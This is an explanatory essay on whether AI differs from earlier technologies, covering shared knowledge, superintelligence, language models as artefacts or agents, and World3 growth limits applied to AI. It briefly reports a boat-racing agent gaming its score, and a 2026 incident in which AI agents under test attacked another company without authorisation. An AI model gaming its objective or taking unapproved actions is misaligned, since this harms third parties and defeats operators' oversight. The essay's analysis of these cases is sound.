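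Their argument does show that intelligence alone does not give anyone power. A brilliant person in 50,000 BC could not have built a nuclear reactor, because the refined metals, instruments and knowledge of physics did not exist. By the same reasoning, a brilliant machine would need laboratories, factories and other people's cooperation to do very much. Unlike the prehistoric person, though, it would start with today's technology.

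AI could add to human power or compete with it, depending on whether it is more like an axe or the person who made the axe. A machine that does nothing until someone uses it makes its owner more powerful. But if a machine could invent tools and use them to pursue its own goals, the history of people using tools would no longer be a guide to who ends up with power.

### Machines that share what they learn

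If shared knowledge explains human success, machines are fairly well placed to repeat it. A surgeon needs years to pass on her skill, and the student may never be as good, whereas an engineer can copy a trained program exactly, as many times as the hardware allows. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of duplicate Einsteins who pass complete skills to one another, and suggests that humans may have only just begun to benefit from shared knowledge. The AI Futures Project adds that even if AI never surpassed the brightest people, it would run many times faster and its makers could mass-produce it.

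The rejoinder is good but incomplete, because sharing knowledge could be a threshold, with most of the benefit coming from being able to share at all and much less from sharing perfectly. Yudkowsky sketches a case in which a civilisation's achievements depend on the largest body of thinking its members can combine. On the simplest count, a hundred million individuals who share nothing achieve only what one of them could achieve alone, while a thousand who share 1 per cent of their thinking do as well as ten minds working as one. A hundred million who share 1 per cent are equivalent to a million minds working as one, whereas a thousand perfectly connected machines are equivalent to only a thousand.

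In this example, once there are a million machines, they catch up with the humans. So the outcome depends on how many copies someone can afford to run, and perfect sharing alone does little to determine it. Yudkowsky also points out that printing seems to have done more for civilisation than speech or writing had, which is hard to explain if most of the benefit came from crossing the threshold.

Machines may also gain only a limited amount from sharing what humans already know. Bostrom suggested that an AI could improve quickly by absorbing something like the Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. This reply is a little too quick, since no one has read more than a tiny fraction of the library, and a reader who knew all of it might connect results that no specialist has put side by side. But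 Thorstad is right that reading can't replace finding out things that nobody has written down.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the most valuable new knowledge would require experiments on people or institutions, and that societies will not let AI developers run as many of these experiments as they like. They give the example of self-driving cars, which improved by driving in more realistic conditions and collecting better data. This took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road at each step. The program AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

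The AI Futures Project answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and sometimes learns to drive passably in ten or twenty hours. If people need so little experience, the twenty years reflect how inefficiently current programs learn, not a fixed limit on learning. That seems a fair reply about driving, though the teenager already has many years' experience of seeing and moving. It works less well for questions such as whether a drug causes cancer after ten years, because the answer does not exist yet.

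### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

The comparison between species assumes that one creature can meaningfully be called more intelligent than another. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, and the ape tests give a reason for doubt. The chimpanzees were better with the stick and the children were better at learning from a demonstration, so the ranking depends on the task. Even so, humans have power over chimpanzees, including those in the sanctuaries that humans run.

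The AI Futures Project makes much the same point with Mozart and a tree shrew. It may be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about both. The group draws the same lesson from the jumbo jet in the parody by Garfinkel and colleagues. It is a real puzzle whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a man, or whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if size means weight, but such puzzles matter only in a few odd cases.

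The parody also mocks the demand to compare AI with people who use AI, remarking that a man standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train alone. But the joke helps Narayanan and Kapoor's side state its case. The man adds only his own height, so the question is how much a person still adds to what the machine can do. In chess a person adds almost nothing, but in running a hospital presumably a great deal.

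The parody shows that people can rank things without a single scale, but not that they can say *how much* more intelligent one thing is than another. Some forecasts depend on such a measurement. Thorstad quotes two advocates of rapid self-improvement, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who have in mind a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a human. He notes that transistor counts in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which hardly anyone believes. Forecasters who speak of intelligence doubling every year should explain what quantity is doubling.

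Superintelligence in the usual sense does not depend on any such account. It requires only a comparison on each task, and for most tasks people can already tell better performance from worse. The concept is therefore coherent. Superintelligence could still be impossible, for instance if people are already close to the best achievable performance on many tasks, as Narayanan and Kapoor think they are in forecasting elections.

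### Deutsch's universality

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that machines could one day think as people do, but he denies that any mind could be of a higher kind than ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood.

Deutsch draws an analogy with computers. Above a fairly low threshold of design, every computer can perform any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that explanation has a similar threshold and that humans are past it. An artificial mind might think faster than a person or remember more, but people can make up for both with paper, computers and other aids. If he is right, humans and future machines are both past the threshold and chimpanzees are not, so the comparison with gorillas fails.

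Yudkowsky discusses a very similar idea from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), the "General Intelligence Theorem" that a mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. This is why Egan's future has fast minds but no superintelligences. Yudkowsky objects that universality in the computer's sense is too easy to achieve, and that even an immortal mouse would have it. Some people probably cannot learn linear algebra. If one of them were immortal and never bored, he could simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, step by step, on an endless paper tape. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person simulating him still would not.

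This is a strong reply to anyone who infers universal understanding from universal computation. It is weaker against Deutsch, because his claim is about the ability to create explanations, which the mouse lacks. He could also say that people who fail at algebra lack the right ideas or the interest, and that nothing in their brains prevents them from learning it. The evidence is thin on both sides. Yudkowsky concedes that every future technology anyone has imagined seems to be within reach of human abstraction. But people could hardly have imagined technologies beyond that reach, so the same would be true if Deutsch were wrong.

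Even if Deutsch is right, a machine with general intelligence would be very unlike an ordinary artefact. It could produce new explanations and use them to create new technologies, and Deutsch holds that it would be a person. On his argument, people could in principle follow the thoughts of any such machine, but they might not be able to do so in time. A machine that thought as well as a good scientist, but a hundred times faster, would do a century of thinking in a year.

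Narayanan and Kapoor answer that speed is irrelevant in most areas, because few tasks require very fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. That is true of work that mostly involves waiting for a patient to recover or a building to go up, but it is less convincing for mathematics or software design, where thinking takes most of the time.

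## The language model as artefact, social technology and agent

Deutsch's thinking machine does not exist yet, but language models do, and people disagree about what sort of thing they are. Companies build them deliberately, as they build bridges and toasters, but the engineers usually cannot explain in detail why a model gave a particular answer. Some social scientists class the models with libraries and markets, while other people think they are becoming more like employees.

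### What makes something an artefact

The usual philosophical definition of an artefact, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* traces back to Aristotle, has three conditions. Someone must make the object intentionally, which excludes the shavings that fall from a carving. They must modify some material to make it, which excludes a stick that someone picks up and throws for a dog. And they must make it for a purpose, which excludes the scraps left when someone tears up paper for no reason.

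Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, ask how an artefact's purpose and material fit together. A physicist can describe a screwdriver's mass, shape and hardness, but we can't tell from that description alone whether it is a good screwdriver. We also need to know its function, which comes from what people intend to do with it. Intention isn't enough either, because the steel must have a structure suited to that function. Kroes and Meijers therefore define a technical artefact as a designed physical structure that realises an intended function. The designer's job is to find such a structure.

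This gives makers a special kind of knowledge. Spoon-makers could hardly all be wrong about what makes something a spoon, whereas biologists could all be wrong about what makes an animal a whale. *Realism and Human Kinds* (Thomasson 2003) argues that people's beliefs and intentions help determine what artefacts are, which protects people from some kinds of ignorance and error about them. But the philosopher Koslicki explains that although a maker sets the standard of success for her own work, she may not know whether she has met it.

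### How engineers make a language model

Engineers design part of a language model in the ordinary way. They choose its architecture, usually a transformer, which passes information about a text through many layers of simple units. They also choose the training text and the training objective, a quantity that the training procedure is designed to minimise.

In the main phase of training, that quantity measures prediction error. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, the error is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The training procedure works backwards through the layers, calculates how each of the model's numbers affected the error, and adjusts the numbers accordingly. The formula contains nothing about grammar, French or chemistry. The model acquires whatever helps it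 predict, and many abilities help because the training text includes people translating, arguing and writing programs.

The model can now continue a text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They pay people to rate its answers, then adjust it to make the kinds of answers those people prefer more likely. They may also give it problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a test, and reward correct solutions.

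Finally, a company may run the model in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a written goal, carries out the action the model writes, adds the result to the text and runs the model again to get the next action. This turns a system that produces text into what the industry calls an agent.

In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi write that the mathematics of language models is well understood, but many details of how the finished models work remain obscure. A model has its own internal ways of simplifying language, some of which may not correspond to any human concept.

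A language model easily meets the three conditions of the usual definition. It fits Kroes and Meijers's account less well, because engineers design a training procedure, which then finds most of the model's structure. Kroes and Meijers regarded even ordinary computer programs as an awkward case, similar in some ways to screwdrivers and in others to codes of law. But a programmer normally has a reason for every line of an ordinary program, whereas nobody has a reason for any particular number in a language model.

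A language model's makers do have the kind of knowledge that Koslicki describes, since they wrote the objective and know what they asked for. But they have to test the model to find out whether it can translate Welsh. The philosopher Steven Schwartz argued in 1978 that natural kinds, unlike artefacts, have hidden natures. In this respect a language model is more like a newly discovered animal than a chair, and researchers in a field called interpretability are trying to work out what goes on inside it.

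### Dogs and medicines

For thousands of years, people have used things they did not design in detail or understand. A sheepdog breeder decides that she wants a dog that gathers sheep, and she chooses which animals to mate. Heredity provides the variation. No breeder has ever known how the dog's brain produces the herding behaviour.

Medicine has similar cases. In 1909, Paul Ehrlich's laboratory found a treatment for syphilis, later sold as Salvarsan, by testing hundreds of arsenic compounds on infected animals. Ehrlich had reasons for trying arsenic, but he relied on the tests to choose the compound, and doctors prescribed it without knowing exactly how it worked.

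The anthropologist Dan Sperber calls domesticated plants and animals biological artefacts. He argues that they shade into nature so gradually that social scientists should stop using "artefact" as a theoretical term. The philosopher Steven Vogel thinks that every artefact goes beyond what its maker intended, because building anything means relying on processes that the builder did not design, as a baker relies on yeast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out both arguments. Together they make it hard to treat training as a complete break with the past, even though it separates language models from electric motors.

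The comparison also has a practical use. Societies learned to manage medicines and dangerous animals without fully understanding them, by requiring trials for medicines and making owners liable for their animals.

Trials work less well for a language model, however. A medicine goes to patients with a particular complaint, so a trial can test its most important use, but people ask a general-purpose model for things no tester thought of. Training is also much faster than breeding. A dog breeder waits for each generation to grow up, while a training run can make many thousands of rounds of adjustments in a few months. So a developer can produce an unfamiliar model long before anyone has much experience of the last version.

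### A technology like writing or the market

Farrell and Shalizi had earlier written *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), an article in *Science*, with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. They argue that large AI models are a new way for people to use what other people have learned, with precedents in writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, and that it is a mistake to view the models mainly as intelligent agents.

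Writing and print make information available to people who were not there when someone first expressed it. Markets and bureaucracies summarise information, and people act on the summaries. A builder who sees the price of copper rise will use less copper, without knowing whether a mine has closed or a new factory has opened. The price is useful because it leaves out nearly everything else about the copper trade. On this view, a language model summarises an enormous body of text in a form that people can question and rearrange. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter-writers and the people who rated the model's answers.

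Every such summary loses something, and the loss usually hurts some people more than others. In Farrell and Shalizi's example, merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting each load. Grain elevator owners could then mix good grain with worse until the mixture only just qualified for the better grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how, because the system looked so technical.

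Language models lose different information. Training rewards good average performance, so it trades accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones. If a ministry uses a model to summarise thousands of public comments, the model will probably find the main themes. It is more likely to miss a single comment describing a problem nobody in the ministry had heard of, which may be the most valuable one.

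On this view, history is still a guide to AI, but the relevant history is that of earlier social technologies. Steam and electricity had social effects but were not themselves ways of organising knowledge, and Farrell and colleagues expect large models to have markedly different effects. The comparison with social technologies does not make AI harmless. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took grain accordingly, and more than 30 million people starved.

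Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* contrasts this idea with both *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. He borrows Shalizi's suggestion that the singularity has already happened, and that it was the industrial revolution. Markets and bureaucracies are vast systems that process information, tend to expand and are indifferent to the people they harm. Nobody fully controls them, yet they have no intentions, so if Farrell is right, a technology can escape human control without being an agent.

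The argument is convincing about where a model's knowledge comes from but less so about what the model is. A person also gets most of her knowledge from other people, as Henrich's example of the starving explorers shows, yet she is still an agent. Farrell and colleagues do say that real agents can act on a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and devise new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do all this one day, but in March 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from it.

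In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi still call the agent view a category error. They cite Hägele and colleagues (2026), who report that models become more of a "hot mess" the longer they reason, and that more scale does not readily fix this. If that holds generally, it is good evidence against the idea that a model could steadily pursue a plan for months. Farrell and Shalizi also point out that training minimises an error but the finished model does not. This is a good reason not to infer a model's goals from its training objective, but it does not show that the model has no goals. Natural selection favoured whatever helped human ancestors reproduce, yet people pursue many other goals.

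### "Is A.I. special?"

Iason Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi take up this question in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), a chapter on how to make AI systems act in line with human values. They begin with what AI has in common with earlier technologies. People worried about injustice, safety and unintended consequences long before AI, and even a bridge can embody someone's values. They cite a well-known claim that the low bridges built by Robert Moses, who shaped much of twentieth-century New York, limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white districts to more affluent public spaces.

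They then list ways in which AI may differ. One is opacity, although dogs and medicines are also opaque. The others depend on how freely a system can respond to its surroundings. A hammer cannot respond at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett finds a first degree of freedom in a simple switch that the environment can turn on or off. A large network of switches has many more possibilities, and if it also learns, it can find solutions that surprise the people who built it.

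Researchers trained a program to get the highest score in a boat-racing computer game called CoastRunners, assuming it would have to finish the race. Instead it went in circles, crashing into obstacles and collecting points, and never finished.

Artefacts rarely fail in this way. A blunt knife cuts badly, but the boat did something very well that its makers did not want. Dogs can fail like the boat, for instance when a terrier bred to dig for rats digs up the lawn. Engineers who are used to looking for broken parts may not notice a system that works perfectly towards the wrong goal.

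Gabriel and Ghazavi also argue that designers can build a richer set of values into an AI system than into a simpler object. Someone can design a car with compassion for pedestrians, but it makes little sense to ask whether the car itself is compassionate. We can ask how an AI system would treat people across many situations, including ones its designers never considered. We judge a person's character the same way, although an AI system could behave kindly in every situation without feeling anything.

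Their last candidate is Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with goals. We can predict a simple machine's behavior from its physics or design instead. A language model's physics is too complicated for this and much of its design is unknown, so asking what it is trying to do is often the only practical method. But the stance's usefulness does not prove that something is an agent. People also predict markets by asking what the market wants, and Farrell and colleagues would say that people are prone to the same mistake with chatbots.

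Part of this dispute is about what "agent" means. Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, mention a technical usage in which anything that creates change is an agent, even a chemical catalyst. At the other extreme, Farrell and colleagues expect an agent to devise new goals of its own. Neither usage helps much in deciding whether to leave a system running unattended overnight.

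It is more useful to define an agent as something that chooses its actions to reach a goal, because we then know what to expect if something gets in its way. A coding agent fits this definition, even though a person gave it the task, because it will usually try a different repair if its first one fails a test. A sheepdog is also an agent, although the farmer decides which sheep to move. Brundage and Bryson take a similar middle position. They compare AI to electricity as a general-purpose technology and deny that it is a life form with goals of its own, but they add that intelligence by its nature involves acting, partly independently and not entirely predictably.

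### Agents that engineers can copy

Agency alone does not make AI unprecedented, since dogs are also opaque, learn, and act towards goals. Its novelty lies more in combining agency with copying. When the neural-network pioneer Hinton left Google in 2023, he stressed that 10,000 neural networks can each have their own experiences and instantly share what they learn. He compared this to 10,000 people among whom "as soon as one person learns something, all of us know it" (quoted in Whittle and Salvado, 2023).

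| | Learns skills | Acts towards a goal | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheepdog | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seedless grapevine | No | No | Nearly, from cuttings |
| Medicine | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary computer program | Rarely | Only as its author wrote it | Yes |
| Language model run as an agent | Yes, in training | Yes, usually one that people set | Yes |

No technology before the language model has both acted towards goals and let people copy everything it has learned. People can't copy a trained sheepdog's skill, which dies with the dog. Growers can propagate a good vine almost indefinitely, but the vine has learned nothing.

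Hinton's "instantly" needs some qualification. Copies can pool their learning during training because they have identical numbers. Each copy works out how its share of the data would change those numbers, the system averages the proposed changes, and every copy applies the average. Models in use mostly do not learn this way. Farrell and Shalizi note that the most advanced models are so expensive to train that companies update them only at long intervals. Between updates, a copy that discovers something during a job can write it down for the others, much as a person would, but the discovery does not change their numbers.

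Copies also share their mistakes. If *N* judges estimate something, each with errors of variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the variance of their average estimate is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*). If the judges are independent, ρ is zero, and averaging 10,000 estimates divides the variance by 10,000. If ρ is 0.5, the variance never falls below half of σ², so 10,000 copies are about as accurate as two independent judges. Copying is therefore much better for getting more work done than for getting a second opinion. Farrell and colleagues suggest making different models debate one another, which would help to the extent that the models' errors differed.

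### The unauthorised actions of 2026

The question of agency became practical in 2026. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August) describes how agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company without authorisation.

People who regard such systems as agents can point out that nobody told the systems to do this. They took steps towards their task that their operators had not approved, and they worked together, which faulty appliances don't do.

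The other reading is that people failed to secure and supervise their software. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) give general grounds for this reading in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, arguing that words such as "autonomous" and "agentic" merge software, human labour, security arrangements and hardware into one imaginary actor, which draws attention away from the companies that built and deployed the system. OpenAI chose the task, supplied the computers and decided how closely to monitor the system. A company might well prefer a story about a powerful new kind of mind to one about its own poor precautions.

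These readings are more compatible than they look. If a farmer leaves a gate open and his bull gets out, the farmer is at fault, even though the bull walked out by itself. The second reading is the better guide to who should answer for the damage, since Luccioni and LaCroix are right that calling a product an agent should not excuse its maker. But the first is more useful for preventing further damage. An engineer who secures an ordinary program can concentrate on accidents and hostile outsiders. If the program may try other routes when its first one fails, she also has to guard against the program's own actions.

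## The Limits to Growth model of 1972 and its application to AI

Copying a language model is easy, but every copy needs chips and electricity to run. This raises an old objection to unbounded growth of any kind: the Earth is finite. The best-known statement of this objection is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller that Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote for the Club of Rome, an international association concerned with global problems. Their team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built World3, a computer model of the world economy, and ran it from 1900 to 2100 under a dozen sets of assumptions. In most runs, growth ended in a steep decline.

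### How World3 works

World3 tracks a few stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down like the water in a bath. The main ones are population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, non-renewable resources and long-lived pollution. At each step, the program calculates how fast each stock is growing or shrinking and updates it.

Two feedback loops drive the growth. More people have more children, although the effect takes 15 to 30 years, as Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) explain in *Recalibration of limits to growth*. Factories also produce goods that their owners can invest in more factories. Other loops hold growth back. Industry uses up resources and gives off pollution, which reduces harvests, and farmland is limited.

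If everyone felt a limit as they approached it, growth would slow and level off without a crash. Overshoot, or growth past the level that resources can sustain, happens because the warning comes late. In World3's usual settings, for example, long-lived pollution takes 20 years to have its effect. Suppose emissions grow at a rate g, and people react only when they see the harm, D years after the emissions that caused it. By then emissions are e^(gD) times the level that proved harmful. With a delay of 20 years, that is about 1.8 times if emissions grow by 3 per cent a year, and about 20 times if they grow by 15 per cent.

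Overshoot becomes collapse when it lowers the limit. An oversized fishing fleet can land big catches for some years by taking fish that would have bred. When the catches fall, the sea supports fewer boats than it did at the start.

### The standard run and fifty years of data

In World3's standard run, historical trends continue. As resources become scarcer, industry has to put more of its capital into extracting them, which leaves less for farms, schools, hospitals and new factories. Food, services and industrial output fall, and population follows. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) reports that living standards in this run stop rising at about the present day and drop sharply from around 2030. *The Limits to Growth* did not predict that resources would run out by 1990, though critics have often claimed it did.

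Graham Turner compared the standard run with real data in 2008 and again in 2012, and both times he found that it fitted better than the alternatives he tried. Herrington used newer data and the model's 2004 version, and she got a different result. She compared ten variables with four scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumptions | What ends growth | Variables it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Historical trends continue | Resource depletion, then collapse | 4 |
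| Doubled resources | Twice the non-renewable resources | Pollution, then collapse | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Doubled resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Rising cost of technology, then decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

The counts add up to more than ten because Herrington credited every scenario that tied for the best fit. In the two scenarios that did best, growth halts within a decade or so of 2020. Only one of them ends in collapse, so she left open whether collapse would follow.

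The close fit is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Herrington points out, the scenarios in the 2004 version hardly differ before 2020. Data up to that date can show that the real world grew roughly as the simulated one did, but not much about what happens next. A forecaster who had extended the trends of earlier decades might have done nearly as well.

Nebel and colleagues recalibrated the model with a program that varied 35 of its parameters to bring the output as close as possible to eight sets of data, most of them covering the past 50 years. This reduced the overall error by 18 per cent compared with the standard run. In the recalibrated run, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing is unreliable and that the equations hold only while the curves are rising, since a society in collapse would reorganise itself.

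There are other reasons for caution. The recalibrated model fits the data on resources, food and human welfare worse than the standard run does, although resources bring about the collapse. Its best-fitting value for labour force participation is 102 per cent, which would mean more workers than people of working age. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* adds recent vehicle production figures to the graph, and they do not follow the model's industrial curve, which implied a slump by 2025.

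### How growth shortens the life of a stock

The link between growth and depletion does not require a model as elaborate as World3. Take a resource with a total stock S and present yearly use u, and let use grow at a steady rate g. After t years, yearly use is u × e^(gt). Adding up all the use between now and year T gives u × (e^(gT) − 1)/g. The stock runs out when this total equals S, and solving for T gives

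T = ln(1 + gS/u)/g

If the stock would last 1,000 years at present use, S/u is 1,000. It lasts ln(31)/0.03, or about 114 years, if use grows by 3 per cent a year, and ln(151)/0.15, or about 33 years, if use grows by 15 per cent a year.

| Life of the stock at present use | Life at 3% growth | Life at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 46 years | 18 years |
| 1,000 years | 114 years | 33 years |
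| 1,000,000 years | 344 years | 79 years |

A stock a thousand times larger lasts only about 230 years longer if use grows at 3 per cent a year, and 46 years longer at 15 per cent. This is why people who argue from exponential growth care little about exactly how much uranium or coal is left.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a paper by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith for the 2026 System Dynamics Conference, uses the same two growth rates. Nachtrieb and Smith think AI could raise growth in electricity demand from 3 to 15 per cent a year, so that limits that had seemed thousands of years away would be only decades away. One of these limits is waste heat, which *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, describes in detail. Energy from fossil fuels or nuclear fusion ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space, and a planet radiates more only if it gets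 hotter. If energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years.

The weak point of the calculation is its growth rate. AI's electricity use has been growing by 15 per cent a year, but in 2024 it was only 1.5 per cent of the world total. At 15 per cent a year, AI would need about 28 years to reach the present world total, so the estimate of 67 years should be at least 95. Growth also need not stay at 15 per cent for a century. The calculation is better read as proof that such growth must stop than as a forecast that the seas will boil.

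Resources in space would not postpone the end of growth for very long if the growth rate stayed constant. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) cites the physicist Tom Murphy's figures for energy use that grows by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold every century. At that rate, people would need solar panels covering all the Earth's land in less than 350 years, the entire output of the Sun within 1,350 years, and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. At 15 per cent, they would need the Sun's entire output in about 200 years.

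The speed of light sets a further limit. The volume of space that a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of t, the number of years since it set out. If matter is spread evenly, the civilisation's resources can grow by at most a fraction 3/t each year, which is 3 per cent after a century and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years.

Even so, the limit could be very high. The Sun gives off more than ten trillion times as much energy as people now use. An industry that stopped growing at a millionth of the Sun's output would still be millions of times larger than today's.

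### Applying the model to AI

Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025), in *Limits to AI Growth*, apply World3's approach to the AI industry. They examine the technical, economic, ecological and social aspects of its growth and find six barriers: diminishing returns to larger models, a shortage of training data, doubtful profits, a shortage of electricity, pressure to account for environmental damage, and organised public resistance. They then draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and look for patterns that system modellers know from other fields.

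One of these patterns is a quick fix that makes the underlying problem worse. A company that runs short of power buys more generating capacity instead of learning to manage with less, which lets it build larger models that need still more power. Greater efficiency may not help either. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will use power 24 times as efficiently as a leading run of 2024 but will be 5,000 times as large, so each would need about 200 times as much power. Damage to ecosystems and communities does little to slow the companies, because nobody makes them pay for it. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore warn of overshoot and collapse, in which the industry's growth erodes the resources and ecosystems on which it depends.

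The diagrams show well how a solution to one problem can aggravate another. But they contain no quantities, so an arrow for an effect that adds 1 per cent to demand looks the same as an arrow for one that doubles it. They therefore can't show whether or when AI will overshoot. The evidence on profits has also become outdated quickly. Bhardwaj and colleagues reported that 5 per cent of American businesses had genuinely adopted AI, while larger numbers were only experimenting with it. The Census Bureau's figure for July 2026 was 22 per cent, though the two surveys may not have counted the same thing.

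*Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) examines whether World3 can represent computing. The 2004 version has two sources of long-lived pollution, industry and agriculture. The paper adds AI as a third and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It calculates AI's pollution by multiplying the share of industrial output that goes to AI by estimates of the carbon and electronic waste this spending produces, which fall over time as hardware improves. Compared with the standard run, pollution peaks later and 4 per cent higher, and 45 per cent more of it remains in 2100.

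Guliyeva and colleagues call this a proof of concept and say that new evidence could change any of their estimates tenfold. They showed that World3 can accommodate an AI industry and that the model's feedbacks carry the effect forward for decades. They could not show whether AI makes overshoot more likely on balance, because their version includes only the pollution from AI and none of its possible benefits, such as higher crop yields or steelworks that need less energy.

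### Prices and human ingenuity

Economists made a similar complaint about the original models. In 1973 William Nordhaus published "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data", a critique of World2, the model by the engineer Jay Forrester from which World3 developed. Nordhaus objected that Forrester had not tested his equations against data and had left out technical progress and the effect of prices. When copper becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, so builders switch to aluminium or plastic, mining companies dig poorer ores, and scrap becomes worth collecting. In 1992 Nordhaus examined World3 itself and estimated that scarce resources and pollution would slow economic growth by only a fraction of a percentage point a year.

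Forrester replied, as Guliyeva and colleagues recount, that Nordhaus had treated curved relationships as straight lines and compared quantities with different units. Herrington adds that the modellers did test optimistic assumptions about technology. The comprehensive-technology scenario assumes technical progress of 4 per cent a year, which should have cut pollution emissions to 10 per cent below their 2000 level by 2020, yet growth still ends. This answers the charge that the modellers ignored technology, but they also chose what it would cost, and in this scenario its rising cost ends growth.

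A more basic objection is that nobody knows how large S is. The techno-optimist essay *exponentials vs the universe* argues that systems thinkers draw imaginary boundaries around the systems they study. Fracking increased the supply of oil that companies could extract, which raises S in the depletion formula. Solar power can replace oil for many purposes, which makes the original S matter less.

The economist Julian Simon built a theory on this point in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). He argued that human ingenuity is the most important resource because it determines what counts as a resource. Crude oil, for example, was of little use to most people until someone learned to refine it. Shortages raise prices, high prices lead people to look for solutions, and the solutions often leave everyone better off than if the shortage had never occurred. Simon concluded that a growing population brings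 more ideas as well as more people to feed.

In 1980 Simon made a bet about this with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famines in *The Population Bomb*. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the bundle cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the next ten years, yet the bundle lost over half its value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

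The start date helped Simon. Metal prices were high in 1980 after the commodity boom of the 1970s, and economists who later reran the bet across the twentieth century found that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods. Simon's victory therefore looks partly lucky, but this doesn't vindicate Ehrlich. Metal prices depend heavily on recessions, wars and building booms, so a ten-year change in price is a poor measure of how much metal is left in the ground.

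Experience over a longer period has mostly supported Simon's view of resources. Randers, who co-wrote the book, has conceded that fossil fuels proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed. Herrington reports that *Understanding Global Systems Today* (Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues, 2015) found that society had invested more in services, food productivity and reducing pollution than the doubled-resources scenario assumed.

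Pollution is a harder case for Simon, because his mechanism starts with a price. Copper has owners who charge for it, but in most places nobody charges the full cost of emitting carbon dioxide. The economist Robert Solow argued in 1973 that scarcity would increase public demand for higher taxes on scarce resources. Herrington replies that this has not happened, and that governments still subsidise fossil fuels heavily. Randers now expects pollution, especially greenhouse gases, to halt growth before resource shortages do.

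### Whether manufactured ingenuity would help

If ingenuity is the ultimate resource, AI might make it possible to manufacture that resource. This could relax the limits to growth faster than people ever have. But AI could also expand industry, which would use up resources faster.

The depletion formula helps separate the two effects. Suppose output grows at rate g while the resource needed per unit of output falls at rate h. Total use then grows at g − h, which replaces g in the formula. Let h be 4 per cent, the rate of technical progress in the comprehensive-technology scenario. If output grows by 3 per cent a year, use shrinks by 1 per cent a year. All future use then adds up to only 100 times present yearly use, so a stock equal to 1,000 years of present use never runs out. If output grows by 15 per cent a year, use grows by 11 per cent and the same stock is gone in 43 years, only about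 ten years later than it would be without the technical progress.

AI therefore eases the limits if it raises h more than g. The research organisation Forethought has argued that g could become very large, in what it calls an industrial explosion. AI would first direct human workers so well that physical output rises perhaps tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work, including building more robots. Finally, the machines would become very small, because small things, such as bacteria, can usually copy themselves faster than large ones.

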